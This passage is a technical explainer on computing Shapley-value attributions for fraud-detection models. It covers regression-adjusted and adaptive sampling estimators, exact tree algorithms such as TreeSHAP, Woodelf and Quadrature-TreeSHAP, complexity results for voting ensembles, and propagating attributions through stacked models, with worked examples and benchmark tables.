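**RegressionMSR.** In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), Witter, Liu and Musco use boosted trees as the surrogate. The trees take the rows of ones and zeros as inputs and learn to predict v(S). TreeSHAP then computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. However, the trees only approximate the value function, so their Shapley values can stay wrong however large the budget is. RegressionMSR corrects for this using linearity. If h is the surrogate, then

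φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(h) + φᵢ(v − h)

TreeSHAP computes φᵢ(h). The estimator then estimates φᵢ(v − h) from the same sampled coalitions using maximum sample reuse (MSR), a weighted average that adds the values of coalitions containing the feature and subtracts those of the rest. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) explains that MSR is a poor estimator by itself because its variance grows with the square of the values it averages. The residuals v − h are usually much smaller than the scores, so MSR is much less noisy when applied to them than when applied to v.

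**PolySHAP**, by Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but adds terms for the joint effects of features. A two-feature term counts only when both features are present. After the fit, each feature gets its own coefficient plus an equal share of every joint term that includes it. The added terms don't change the target, so PolySHAP, like KernelSHAP, returns the exact Shapley values once it has every coalition. The number of terms limits the method. With 101 features, there are 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triples. The regression needs more coalitions than terms, and its running time grows with the square of the number of terms.

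In **OddSHAP**, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues drop the surrogate terms that cannot affect the Shapley values. They write the surrogate in a different set of terms, one for each group of features T. Each term equals +1 when the coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 when it contains an odd number. If T has an odd number of members, swapping a coalition for its complement flips the term's sign, so the term is odd. If T has an even number of members, the swap leaves the sign unchanged, so the term is even and OddSHAP omits it.

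There are still too many triples to fit, so OddSHAP first fits boosted trees to the sampled pairs and uses the trees to find the largest odd joint effects. It then runs the regression on the single features and those effects, with about one term per ten coalitions, or roughly 1,000 terms for 10,000 coalitions. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values.

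### A benchmark at 100 coalitions per feature

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues presented OddSHAP at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, with a comparison on eight value functions with 14 to 101 features. They explained 30 predictions for each. For tabular data, they used XGBoost ensembles and filled missing features from 50 background cases. TreeSHAP gave the exact Shapley values for comparison. The table shows the mean squared error on three of these datasets with about 100 coalitions per feature (somewhat fewer for Cancer and NHANES). Cancer contains tumor measurements, NHANES is a US health survey, and Crime contains statistics on US communities.

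| Estimator | Cancer (30 features) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR alone | 0.022 | 0.047 | 36 |
| Boosted trees alone | 0.00042 | 0.00070 | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. On Crime, with a budget of 11,126 coalitions, OddSHAP's error was about a twentieth of permutation sampling's. Permutation sampling would need roughly 230,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP, because its squared error is inversely proportional to its budget. MSR and boosted trees were both inaccurate alone on Crime, but RegressionMSR, which uses MSR to correct the boosted trees' estimates, had the second-lowest error.

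OddSHAP had the best average rank, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the image model and the language model, and a method that evaluates a fixed set of coalitions did better on Cancer. That method assumes that joint effects of five or more features are zero, which was nearly true for the tree ensembles but not for the neural networks. The number of coalitions it evaluates grows with the square of the number of features, so it is less practical for data with many features.

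A buyer of a proprietary fraud score should read these results with some caution. Every large model in the benchmark is a tree ensemble, because those are the models whose exact Shapley values researchers can compute. For a 400-feature stack that includes a neural network, an estimator's accuracy has to be extrapolated from these tests. The tests also treat each v(S) as exact, so they do not count any error from using only 50 background cases.

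### Adapting the sample to the model

The methods so far fix their sampling rule before collecting any scores, and that rule distinguishes coalitions only by size, if at all. Three estimators from 2026 use the scores they have already collected to choose where to sample next.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that most existing estimators share one error formula. Each has a surrogate, either explicit, as in RegressionMSR, or implicit, as in KernelSHAP. To a first approximation, the mean squared error is the variance of the surrogate's weighted residuals, divided by the budget. Using a better surrogate, or sampling more often where the surrogate fits badly, can therefore reduce the error.

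Their method, EASE, does both. It uses 20 percent of the budget for a pilot sample to identify which coalition sizes leave large residuals, then uses the rest to sample those sizes more heavily. On six real-world benchmarks, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range up to 200 coalitions per feature. The gains were clearest for valuing sources of training data and for explaining an image classifier. On three random forests for tabular data, which are closer to fraud detection, EASE was only a little better than RegressionMSR. A linear surrogate already explained most of those forests' behavior, which left few residuals to target. The extra computation took little time compared with running the models.

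*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and chooses coalitions one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every coalition. At each step, it evaluates the coalition that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This helps when a few features are responsible for most of the joint effects, since a rule based only on coalition size cannot concentrate on those features. In tests with up to 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG was the most accurate method overall, but refitting the Gaussian process took up to about two minutes per step with 16 or fewer features and up to about 25 minutes with around 100. Rundel and colleagues intend it for problems where each evaluation requires retraining a model.

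*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that overhead by modeling only the odd part of the value function, which halves the data the Gaussian process has to fit, and by refitting the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. It ran 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG with nearly the same accuracy. Averaged over 14 problems, it had a lower error than OddSHAP at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and it sometimes needed only half as many evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

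The remaining overhead is less than a minute for 1,024 evaluations of a 111-feature model, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations of the larger models. It is easier to justify when the model is slow. When one evaluation took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every non-adaptive method for the same total time. At 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. Adaptive sampling therefore suits slow ensembles and models whose vendors charge for each query. Wu's fraud detector would take only about half a millisecond per coalition with 100 background cases, so methods with less overhead are the better choice for a model that fast.

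### What the guarantees leave out

An investigator who gets an alert usually sees a short list of the top reasons, so the order of the attributions can matter more than their exact size. But LeverageSHAP's guarantee limits the regression loss, and through it the total squared error over all features, while the benchmarks report squared error averaged over features and cases. A method can do well on both measures and still put the wrong reason first for a particular payment.

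In the three-feature example, the smallest possible regression loss is 0.066, so with a tolerance of ε = 0.1 the squared errors may add up to 0.010. An estimate of 0.23 for the amount, 0.31 for the device and 0.06 for the card is within that limit, but it reverses the order of the two main reasons. Ruling out this reversal requires an ε below 0.008. One term in LeverageSHAP's budget is proportional to 1/ε, so that term becomes more than 12 times larger.

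Error bars on single attributions are also not enough to rank two features, because the features' errors are usually correlated. With 100 unpaired random orders, the amount's lead of 0.04 over the device has a standard error of about 0.04, twice that of the amount's own attribution, so the estimate would rank the device first about one time in six. Mayer and Wüthrich's formulas include these correlations, so an analyst can use them to compute the standard error of a gap as well as of a single attribution. If the gap between two reasons is not clearly larger than its standard error, the analyst can sample more orders or present the reasons as tied.

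## The case for exact computation: using the structure of tree ensembles

People who favor exact computation argue that nobody needs to estimate Shapley values for a detector that is a sum of decision trees, because TreeSHAP can compute them exactly from the structure of the trees, and often faster. TreeSHAP also supplied the correct values in tests of the sampling estimators.

The argument applies only to sums of trees whose structure the fraud team can inspect, such as Wu's detector or a weighted average of several boosted models' log-odds. A bank that buys its score from a vendor, without access to the trees, still has to estimate Shapley values by sampling.

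### One tree, leaf by leaf

Suppose a tree splits payments by device, then by amount, and then splits only the large payments from new devices by card. As before, the payment to explain has a large amount (A), a new device (D) and a foreign card (C), and the baseline has none of these. The tree has five leaves, and each of the eight coalitions leads to exactly one of them.

| Path to the leaf | Score | Coalitions that reach it | A | D | C |
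|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar device, small amount | 0.02 | none; C | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| familiar device, large amount | 0.10 | A; AC | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| new device, small amount | 0.06 | D; DC | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| new device, large amount, domestic card | 0.48 | AD | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| new device, large amount, foreign card | 0.60 | ADC | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | | | **0.29** | **0.25** | **0.04** |

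A leaf's share of the attributions depends only on how the payment and the baseline compare along the path to it. In their account of the Woodelf algorithm, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, distinguish four possibilities at each split:

- If only the payment's value leads toward the leaf, a coalition must keep that feature to get there.
- If only the baseline's value leads toward the leaf, the coalition must leave the feature out.
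- If both values lead toward it, the split makes no difference.
- If neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf.

For example, the leaf with score 0.48 requires A and D to be kept and C to be missing. If the features are added in random order, the output gains 0.48 once both A and D are present, unless C is already there, and loses it when C is added. C comes after both A and D in a third of the orders. A completes the pair in half of those, so A gets 0.48/6 = 0.08, and so does D. C removes the 0.48 in all of them, so it gets −0.48/3 = −0.16.

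In general, if a leaf with score w requires r features to be kept and e features to be missing, each of the r features gets w / (r × N) and each of the e features gets −w / (e × N), where N = (r + e)! / (r! e!). The probability that all r features arrive before any of the e is 1/N.

This calculation avoids listing the coalitions. Only the relative order of the features on the path matters, so all other features can be ignored. A leaf seven splits deep involves at most seven features, whether the model has 30 or 432. Because Shapley values are linear, an analyst can treat every leaf of every tree separately and add up the results.

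### How TreeSHAP works and what it costs

TreeSHAP has a path-dependent and an interventional version, and Sarpong and Commey note that their attributions differ whenever features are correlated. The leaf rule above is the interventional version with a single baseline. In the path-dependent version, a payment follows both branches when the split feature is missing, so a coalition's value can be a weighted average of several leaves. If a fifth of the training payments from new devices were large, the value of the coalition DC would be a fifth of 0.60 plus four-fifths of 0.06, or 0.168.

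*GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) describes how the algorithm tracks these partial visits. As it walks down the tree, it keeps a table with one entry for each coalition size, which holds the combined weight of all coalitions of that size that are still on the path. One entry per size is enough because the Shapley formula gives coalitions of equal size equal weight. Each split adds a feature to the table and updates every entry. At a leaf, the algorithm removes each feature from the table in turn and credits it with the difference between keeping it and leaving it out. When a feature appears twice on one path, the algorithm removes the earlier occurrence and merges the two.

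A path of depth D has at most D features, and removing one takes about D steps, so each leaf needs about D² steps. For T trees with L leaves each, the running time is O(TLD²). For Wu's 500 trees with up to 128 leaves and a depth of seven, TLD² is about 3.1 million, compared with roughly 10¹³⁰ coalitions of the 432 features. The number of features does not appear in the formula. Extra depth can increase the running time by more than the D² factor, because each extra level can double the number of leaves.

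At three million steps per payment, explaining many payments still takes a long time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that computing SHAP values for a large test set can take longer than training the model. Their algorithm, GPUTreeSHAP, speeds up the computation by processing paths independently. It extracts every path from root to leaf, merges repeated features within each path, and assigns each path to a small group of threads on a graphics processor (GPU).

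With GPUTreeSHAP, one GPU explained 10,000 cases 13 to 19 times faster than 40 processor cores on medium and large models. Eight GPUs explained 1.2 million cases per second for a 100-tree model, compared with about 7,000 for the 40 cores. The cores were faster for batches of fewer than about 180 cases, because starting work on a GPU takes time. GPUTreeSHAP therefore suits a bank that explains a whole day's payments overnight, but it is little help to an investigator waiting for the explanation of one alert.

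### Replacing the sum with an integral

Linear TreeSHAP, an algorithm from 2022, reduced the D² factor to D by writing the contributions along each path as a polynomial. It is exact in theory, but recovering the Shapley values from that polynomial can magnify rounding errors. TreeSHAP, also exact in theory, has a similar weakness in very deep trees. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained increasingly deep models on a set of clothing images. Beyond a depth of 32, TreeSHAP became unstable and its attributions no longer added up to the model's output.

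Their own algorithm avoids the problem by using a different formula for the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is its expected effect when each other feature is kept independently with probability p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1.

In the small tree, the amount has an effect at the leaf with score 0.48 only if the device is kept and the card is missing. Its expected effect there is 0.48 × p × (1 − p), which averages 0.08. At the leaf with score 0.60, the expected effect is 0.60 × p², which averages 0.20. Both averages match the table.

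These curves are low-degree polynomials, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can compute their exact average from their values at a few chosen points. For this tree, two points are enough, p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.79. A path with d different features needs d/2 points, rounded up. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight, which is exact for up to 16 different features per path. In tests on longer paths, the remaining error was no larger than rounding error.

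Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses a fixed number of points, so the work at each split no longer grows with depth. On 12 XGBoost models, it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. The largest gain was on a model with 1,000 trees up to 52 levels deep, where the time to explain 1,000 cases fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.78. On a GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP. The CPU version has replaced TreeSHAP in XGBoost's code. The SHAP Python package calls that code for path-dependent values, so its users get the faster algorithm when they update XGBoost.

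*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature. A tree leaf fits this form because its score counts only if every condition on the path holds. Logistic regression and naive Bayes also fit if their output is the odds, p / (1 − p). QuadraSHAP also handles interventional values, and the computation grows linearly with the number of background cases.

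QuadraSHAP's main addition is an error guarantee. The user sets a tolerance, and the method calculates in advance how many points will keep the error in every attribution within it. For a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation required 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per explanation on a GPU. With a tolerance of one millionth, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the time fell to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee does not cover rounding errors or the choice of background data.

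The wider range of models helps less than it might seem for a fraud ensemble, because odds and log-odds attributions are on different scales. On the log-odds scale, a logistic regression is a weighted sum of its features, so its interventional Shapley values can be computed without an integral.

### Handling a large background

The interventional version requires extra computation because the SHAP package compares each explained case with each background case. Explaining n cases against m background cases therefore takes time proportional to n × m × T × L × D.

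Nadel and Wettenstein measured this on IEEE-CIS with an XGBoost model of 100 trees, each six levels deep. They explained 472,432 transactions against a background of 118,108, or about 56 billion pairs. The SHAP package took 151 seconds to compute path-dependent values, but they estimated that interventional values would take ten days. The package limits this computation by using only the first 100 rows of a larger background table. An analyst who supplies 100,000 payments therefore gets exact Shapley values for a background of 100. If the table is in chronological order, those are the 100 oldest payments.

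Comparing every explained case with every background case is unnecessary. A background case affects a leaf's contribution only through which splits on the path would send it toward the leaf. A path with six splits allows at most 64 such patterns, however many background cases there are. An algorithm can therefore count the background cases with each pattern, then compute the leaf's average contribution for each pattern an explained case could have. For each explained case, it only has to look up the matching entry. The time depends on the total number of explained and background cases, m + n, instead of their product, m × n.

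PLTreeSHAP, from 2023, already had this property. Woodelf, which Nadel and Wettenstein released in November 2025, does the same kind of counting with large array operations that run efficiently on CPUs and GPUs. They tested it on IEEE-CIS and KDD Cup 1999, a standard benchmark for detecting network intrusions.

| Interventional values | IEEE-CIS | KDD Cup 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases explained | 472,432 | 2,984,154 |
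| Background cases | 118,108 | 4,898,431 |
| SHAP package | 10 days (estimate) | 8 years (estimate) |
| GPUTreeSHAP | 14 hours (estimate) | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| Woodelf, processor | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Woodelf, GPU | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

The exact method took twelve seconds for 472,432 transactions, or about 25 microseconds each. Wu's detector would take about 18 times as long to score a single coalition against 100 background cases. The hardware differs and Wu's model has five times as many trees, but a sampler needs thousands of coalitions for each explanation, so the exact method is far faster for this kind of model, as well as more accurate.

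That speed depends on explaining many cases at once. Much of Woodelf's work is preparation that takes as long for one case as for a million, so Nadel and Wettenstein expect the SHAP package or PLTreeSHAP to be faster on small datasets or very deep trees.

Deep trees were the main weakness of both Woodelf and PLTreeSHAP, because their preparation time grows with 3ᴰ, where D is the tree depth. The base is three because each split on the way to a leaf has three possibilities to account for: only the explained case's value leads toward the leaf, only the background case's value does, or both do. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, found that the contribution when both do is the sum of the contributions for the other two possibilities, so it needs no separate calculation. Their algorithm therefore replaces 3ᴰ with 2ᴰ, but adds a factor of D. At a depth of 15, 3ᴰ is about 14 million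 and 2ᴰ is 32,768.

They tested it on IEEE-CIS with LightGBM models of 100 trees, this time using the larger set of 472,432 transactions as the background and explaining the other 118,108.

| Tree depth | 6 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP package (estimates) | 33 days | 97 days | 134 days | 209 days |
| PLTreeSHAP | 186 seconds | 3.8 hours | 12.8 hours (estimate) | out of memory |
| Woodelf | 12 seconds | 58 minutes | 36 hours (estimate) | out of memory |
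| WOODELF-HD | 14 seconds | 104 seconds | 285 seconds | 3 hours |

Trees this deep are common enough to matter. LightGBM sets no depth limit by default, and Wettenstein and colleagues cite a study of 38 datasets in which XGBoost predicted best with a maximum depth of about 13. It is an open question whether any algorithm's running time can scale with m + n without growing exponentially with depth.

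### Which outputs and distributions allow exact computation

These algorithms work because a tree ensemble's score is a sum over leaves. More generally, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that when features are independent, a fast method for computing a model's average output gives a reasonably fast method for computing its Shapley values, and vice versa.

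One direction follows from efficiency, because subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the case's output gives the average output.

The other direction, computing Shapley values from the model's average output, takes more work. The Shapley formula needs only the total value of all coalitions of each size. To find these totals, Van den Broeck and colleagues shift the distribution of every feature toward its value in the explained case, by an amount that depends on a number z. The model's average output under the shifted distribution is a weighted sum of the totals, with the weight for size k proportional to zᵏ. Repeating this with enough different values of z gives as many equations as there are totals. Solving them gives the totals, and the formula then gives the Shapley values.

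When features are independent, the average output of a sum of trees is easy to compute. It is the sum of each leaf's score times the probability of reaching that leaf. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the same average is #P-hard to compute for logistic regression if its output is a probability. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No efficient algorithm is known for any #P-hard problem, and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

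This result also applies to boosted models, because a boosted classifier whose trees each make a single split on a yes-or-no feature is a logistic regression. So no efficient method is known for computing exact Shapley values for the probability output of boosted models in general, even though the values for their log-odds are easy to compute.

The test also requires independent features. When features are dependent, computing Shapley values under the conditional value function is hard even for the simplest models. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this for a model that only outputs the value of one of its features. The computation is hard if the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others, and also if the training data themselves serve as the distribution.

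Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for a value function that only approximates the conditional expectation. Its designers presented it as a way to compute conditional expectations, but no fast algorithm can compute exact conditional values for trees in general unless many problems believed to be hard also have fast algorithms.

In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) map out the combinations of model, value function and distribution for which exact computation is feasible. For tree ensembles with numerical output, they prove that interventional values can be computed in polynomial time, which means the time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds both for background data given as a list of cases, as in TreeSHAP, and for distributions given by hidden Markov models, which can represent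 dependence between features. Conditional values are computationally hard in both settings.

### Why a vote is harder than a sum

Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values becomes NP-hard when the ensemble outputs a class label, even with a single baseline. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic that have no known efficient algorithm.

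The proof by Marzouk and colleagues uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal is to determine whether any coalition satisfies all m conditions in a list. Each condition can be satisfied in three ways, such as "feature 1 is kept, or feature 4 is missing, or feature 9 is kept". They turn the puzzle into an ensemble by building one small tree for each condition, which votes "fraud" if the coalition satisfies that condition and keeps an extra feature, X. They also add m − 1 trees that always vote "legitimate".

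The ensemble has 2m − 1 trees, so "fraud" needs m votes to win, including one from every condition tree. Adding X to a coalition therefore changes the label only if that coalition solves the puzzle. X's Shapley value is positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero otherwise, so a fast method for computing it could also be used to solve any such puzzle quickly.

The same trees are easy to explain if the output is the share of trees that vote "fraud". Each tree uses at most four features, and its effect on the share doesn't depend on the other trees, so an analyst can explain the trees one at a time and average the results. If the output is a majority vote, one tree's vote matters only when the others are nearly tied. An exact calculation then requires information about how the trees' votes coincide across coalitions, and explaining the trees separately discards that information.

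The difficulty of computing exact SHAP values depends on whether they explain a number or a label, although Marzouk and colleagues summarize the result as a gap between soft and hard voting. If a soft vote averages the trees' scores and then applies a threshold, its label is as hard to explain as a majority vote, because a majority vote is the special case in which every tree scores 0 or 1 and the threshold is one half. TreeSHAP can, however, exactly explain the vote count behind a hard vote. The hardness of voting does not affect Wu's detector, which only ranks payments.

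### Fewer trees or smaller trees

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines which ways of simplifying an ensemble make its predicted label easier to explain. It considers ensembles that choose a class by majority or weighted vote, and assumes that the features are independent.

Computing Shapley values remains #P-hard even if every member of the ensemble has a fixed, small size. The 3-SAT construction gives a sense of why, since none of its trees uses more than four features and all of the difficulty comes from combining them.

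Reducing the number of trees does help. Bassan and colleagues give an algorithm that takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, because it can go through the combinations of leaves that a case might reach. Three trees with 128 leaves each have about 2 million combinations, but ten such trees have about 10²¹, far too many to go through. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid growth with the number of trees in the exponent.

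The computational benefit is specific to trees. Computing Shapley values is #P-hard even for a single linear classifier, which assigns a label by checking whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. The problem becomes tractable if the classifier's weights are small whole numbers, but it is hard again for an ensemble of such classifiers combined by voting.

For a fraud model that outputs a score, many shallow trees are faster to explain with TreeSHAP than a few deep ones. TreeSHAP's running time grows only in proportion to the number of trees, while each extra level of depth can double the number of leaves. Boosting usually produces many shallow trees anyway. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better when explanations matter, but following that advice would be a mistake for this kind of model.

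### Hard in general, often easy in particular

A hardness proof shows that no algorithm is fast on every ensemble, assuming the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true, but a particular ensemble may still be easy. The 3-SAT construction combines trees in a way that training is unlikely to produce, so a real detector may be much easier to explain.

If a payment and a baseline have the same value for a feature, it makes no difference whether a coalition keeps that feature. A payment that differs from a baseline in only 15 features therefore has 32,768 coalitions to score, even in a model with 432 features, and a computer can score them all for any kind of vote. Bassan and colleagues point out that some harder cases can be translated into well-studied problems with good practical methods, such as finding groups of mutually connected points in a network.

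The hardness results also concern exact values, and attributions for a label are easy to estimate by sampling. Adding a feature can change a 0-or-1 label by at most 1, so 10,000 random feature orders give each attribution a standard error of no more than 0.01, however complicated the vote is. Sampling cannot reliably distinguish a tiny attribution from zero, the distinction the 3-SAT proof depends on, but an investigator who wants the main reasons for an alert usually doesn't need to make that distinction.

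## The case for explaining a stack layer by layer

TreeSHAP cannot explain Almalki and Masud's fraud stack, even though the stack's meta-learner and three base models all consist of decision trees. A sampling estimator such as KernelSHAP can, but it has to run all four models for every coalition and background case. The alternative, propagation, is to explain each layer separately with a fast method suited to it, then pass the credit back from the final score to the original features.

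### Why a stack of trees is not a sum of trees

TreeSHAP depends on every split testing a single feature. A split in Almalki and Masud's meta-learner might test whether the LightGBM model's fraud score is above 0.4. That score comes from many trees and up to 30 features, so a path with seven such splits can involve all 30 features instead of at most seven.

Rewriting the stack as a single tree is impractical because an analyst would have to list every combination of leaves that pushes the LightGBM score above 0.4. A model with 100 trees of 64 leaves each has up to 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of leaves.

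A linear meta-learner is much easier to explain, because Shapley values are linear. *ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) uses logistic regression to combine XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest into a stack that detects fraud and rule-breaking in companies' purchasing records. The stack's log-odds are therefore a weighted sum of the base models' predictions. But if those predictions are probabilities, the analyst needs attributions for the boosted models' probabilities, and no efficient exact method is known for those in general. If the meta-learner took the boosted models' log-odds instead, the stack's log-odds would be a weighted sum of trees, which TreeSHAP could explain exactly.

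### Three alternatives to propagation

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) wrapped a whole credit-risk stack (four boosted models, a neural network and a small neural meta-learner) in a single function and ran a permutation estimator on it with 200 background cases. They argue that attributions from one base model would describe a model that does not make the decision.

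This approach targets the right quantity but takes a lot of computation. The stack has 17 inputs. It averages five copies of each base model, so one run requires 25 base-model predictions. Following one feature order and its reverse for a single loan takes about 6,600 runs, or 165,000 base-model predictions. Pratama and Tseng explained 100 of their 6,517 test cases.

**Explaining only the meta-learner.** *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a stack that detects a heart-valve defect from ultrasound video. Five neural networks each output two probabilities, which gives the meta-learner ten inputs. The researchers used TreeSHAP for an XGBoost meta-learner and KernelSHAP for the other types. The calculation is quick with so few inputs, but it attributes the prediction to the neural networks rather than to features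 of the video. In a fraud stack, an investigator would similarly learn that the CatBoost model raised the score, but not how the amount or the device contributed.

One approach is to explain a single base model in place of the whole stack. *Stacked ensemble-based mutagenicity prediction model using multiple modalities with graph attention network* (2024) does this for a stack that predicts whether chemicals cause genetic mutations. SHAP values for the meta-learner ranked LightGBM as the most influential of five base models, so the researchers computed SHAP values for LightGBM's own features. Those values don't account for the other four models or for how the meta-learner combines the predictions. When the stack's final prediction differs from LightGBM's, they explain a prediction that the stack did not make.

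### The generalized rescale rule

Propagation grew out of DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backward through the layers of a neural network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) extended it to stacks that mix neural networks with trees in their paper *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They developed the idea further in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. The 2021 preprint of the second paper still called the method DeepSHAP, which was already the name of a method for neural networks alone. The 2022 journal version renamed it Generalized DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP.

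Its central formula is the generalized rescale rule. For a stack with one layer of base models and a single baseline, it works as follows:

1. Score the case and the baseline with every base model.
2. Divide the change in the stack's output among the base models' scores. Call base model j's credit ψⱼ.
3. Divide the change in each base model's score among the features. Call feature i's part φᵢ(fⱼ).
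4. Give feature i the total

φᵢ = Σⱼ ψⱼ × φᵢ(fⱼ) / [ fⱼ(case) − fⱼ(baseline) ]

The fraction is feature i's share of the change in base model j's score, so the method divides each base model's credit among the features in proportion to that model's own attributions. The analyst repeats the calculation for every baseline and averages the results. For steps 2 and 3, Chen and colleagues use interventional TreeSHAP for trees, DeepLIFT for neural networks and an exact formula for linear models.

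The earlier example of a forest and a boosted model illustrates the rule. The meta-learner outputs the lower of their two scores, so the stack's output rises from 0.02 for the baseline to 0.40 for the payment.

| | Forest | Boosted model | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the baseline | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Score for the payment | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Credit from the meta-learner | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
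| Amount's share of the score change | 54% | 78% | |
| Credit passed to the amount | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Credit passed to the device | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The attributions sum to 0.38, as efficiency requires. Each base model's attributions sum to the change in its score, so its features' shares of that change sum to 1, and the features together receive exactly ψⱼ. The meta-learner's attributions are also efficient, so the ψⱼ sum to the change in the stack's output. The same argument extends layer by layer to deeper stacks, and it works for any attribution method that satisfies efficiency within each layer.

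If a base model gives the case and the baseline the same score, the fraction would require dividing by zero, so the rule sets it to zero. This does not change the total when Shapley values divide the meta-learner's output, because an unchanged input gets no credit.

### A correct total with the wrong shares

The exact Shapley values in this example are 0.21 for the amount and 0.17 for the device. Propagation ranks them correctly but gives a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.04.

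The error arises because the propagation rule evaluates the meta-learner only on the scores each base model gives the complete payment or the baseline. When the amount is known but the device is not, the forest's score is 0.10 and the boosted model's is 0.30. Exact Shapley values depend on the meta-learner's output for these intermediate scores, which the rule never computes.

The problem is clearer in a smaller example. Let x₁ be 1 if the device is new and x₂ be 1 if the amount is large. One base model outputs x₁, the other outputs x₁ × x₂, and the meta-learner multiplies the two outputs. The baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 1).

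| Features kept | First base model | Second base model | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stack outputs 1 only when both features are present, so the exact Shapley values are ½ and ½. Propagation first gives each base model ½, because both scores rise from 0 to 1 and the meta-learner multiplies them. The first base model passes its whole ½ to x₁, and the second splits its ½ equally between x₁ and x₂. The final attributions are ¾ for x₁ and ¼ for x₂. They add up to 1 but violate symmetry, because the two features contribute equally to every coalition.

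A single model that outputs x₁ × x₂ gives the same result as this stack for all four coalitions, and its attributions are ½ and ½. Propagated attributions can therefore depend on how an engineer arranged the models, even when the arrangement doesn't change any score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that the method gives a biased estimate of the interventional Shapley values and may violate implementation invariance, the requirement that models with identical outputs get identical attributions. Unlike sampling error, this bias does not shrink with more computation.

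A tree-based meta-learner can produce much larger errors. Suppose that, compared with one baseline, the amount raises a base model's score by 0.300 and the device lowers it by 0.299, so the score moves from 0.4995 to 0.5005. If the meta-learner has a split at 0.5 that adds 0.4 to the output, the rule divides 0.4 by the 0.001 change in score and multiplies both attributions by the result, 400, giving the amount +120 and the device −119.6. The total is still correct, but a feature's exact Shapley value cannot exceed 1 for a score between 0 and 1. Even after averaging over 100 baselines, this one comparison would add 1.2 to the amount's attribution. An analyst who uses propagation with a tree-based meta-learner should therefore check for tiny denominators.

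The rule is exact when the meta-learner is linear and the base models' attributions are exact. If base model j has weight wⱼ in the meta-learner, its credit is wⱼ times the change in its score. The rule divides this credit by the same change, which leaves wⱼ. Feature i's attribution is then the weighted sum of its attributions in the base models, as linearity requires. Propagation adds an approximation only when the meta-learner is non-linear, and in that case linearity cannot be used to combine the base models' attributions either.

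### A credit decision spread over three companies

Unlike sampling, propagation does not require any company to have access to the whole stack. A lender may base a decision partly on a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another. If those companies compute the scores from their own records, the lender cannot find out what the scores would have been for a customer with a different history. It can explain its own model, but it can trace the decision only to a low credit score.

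Chen and colleagues simulated this situation with a public dataset of applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured on a house. The task was to predict whether applicants would repay. The researchers divided 22 features among three models:

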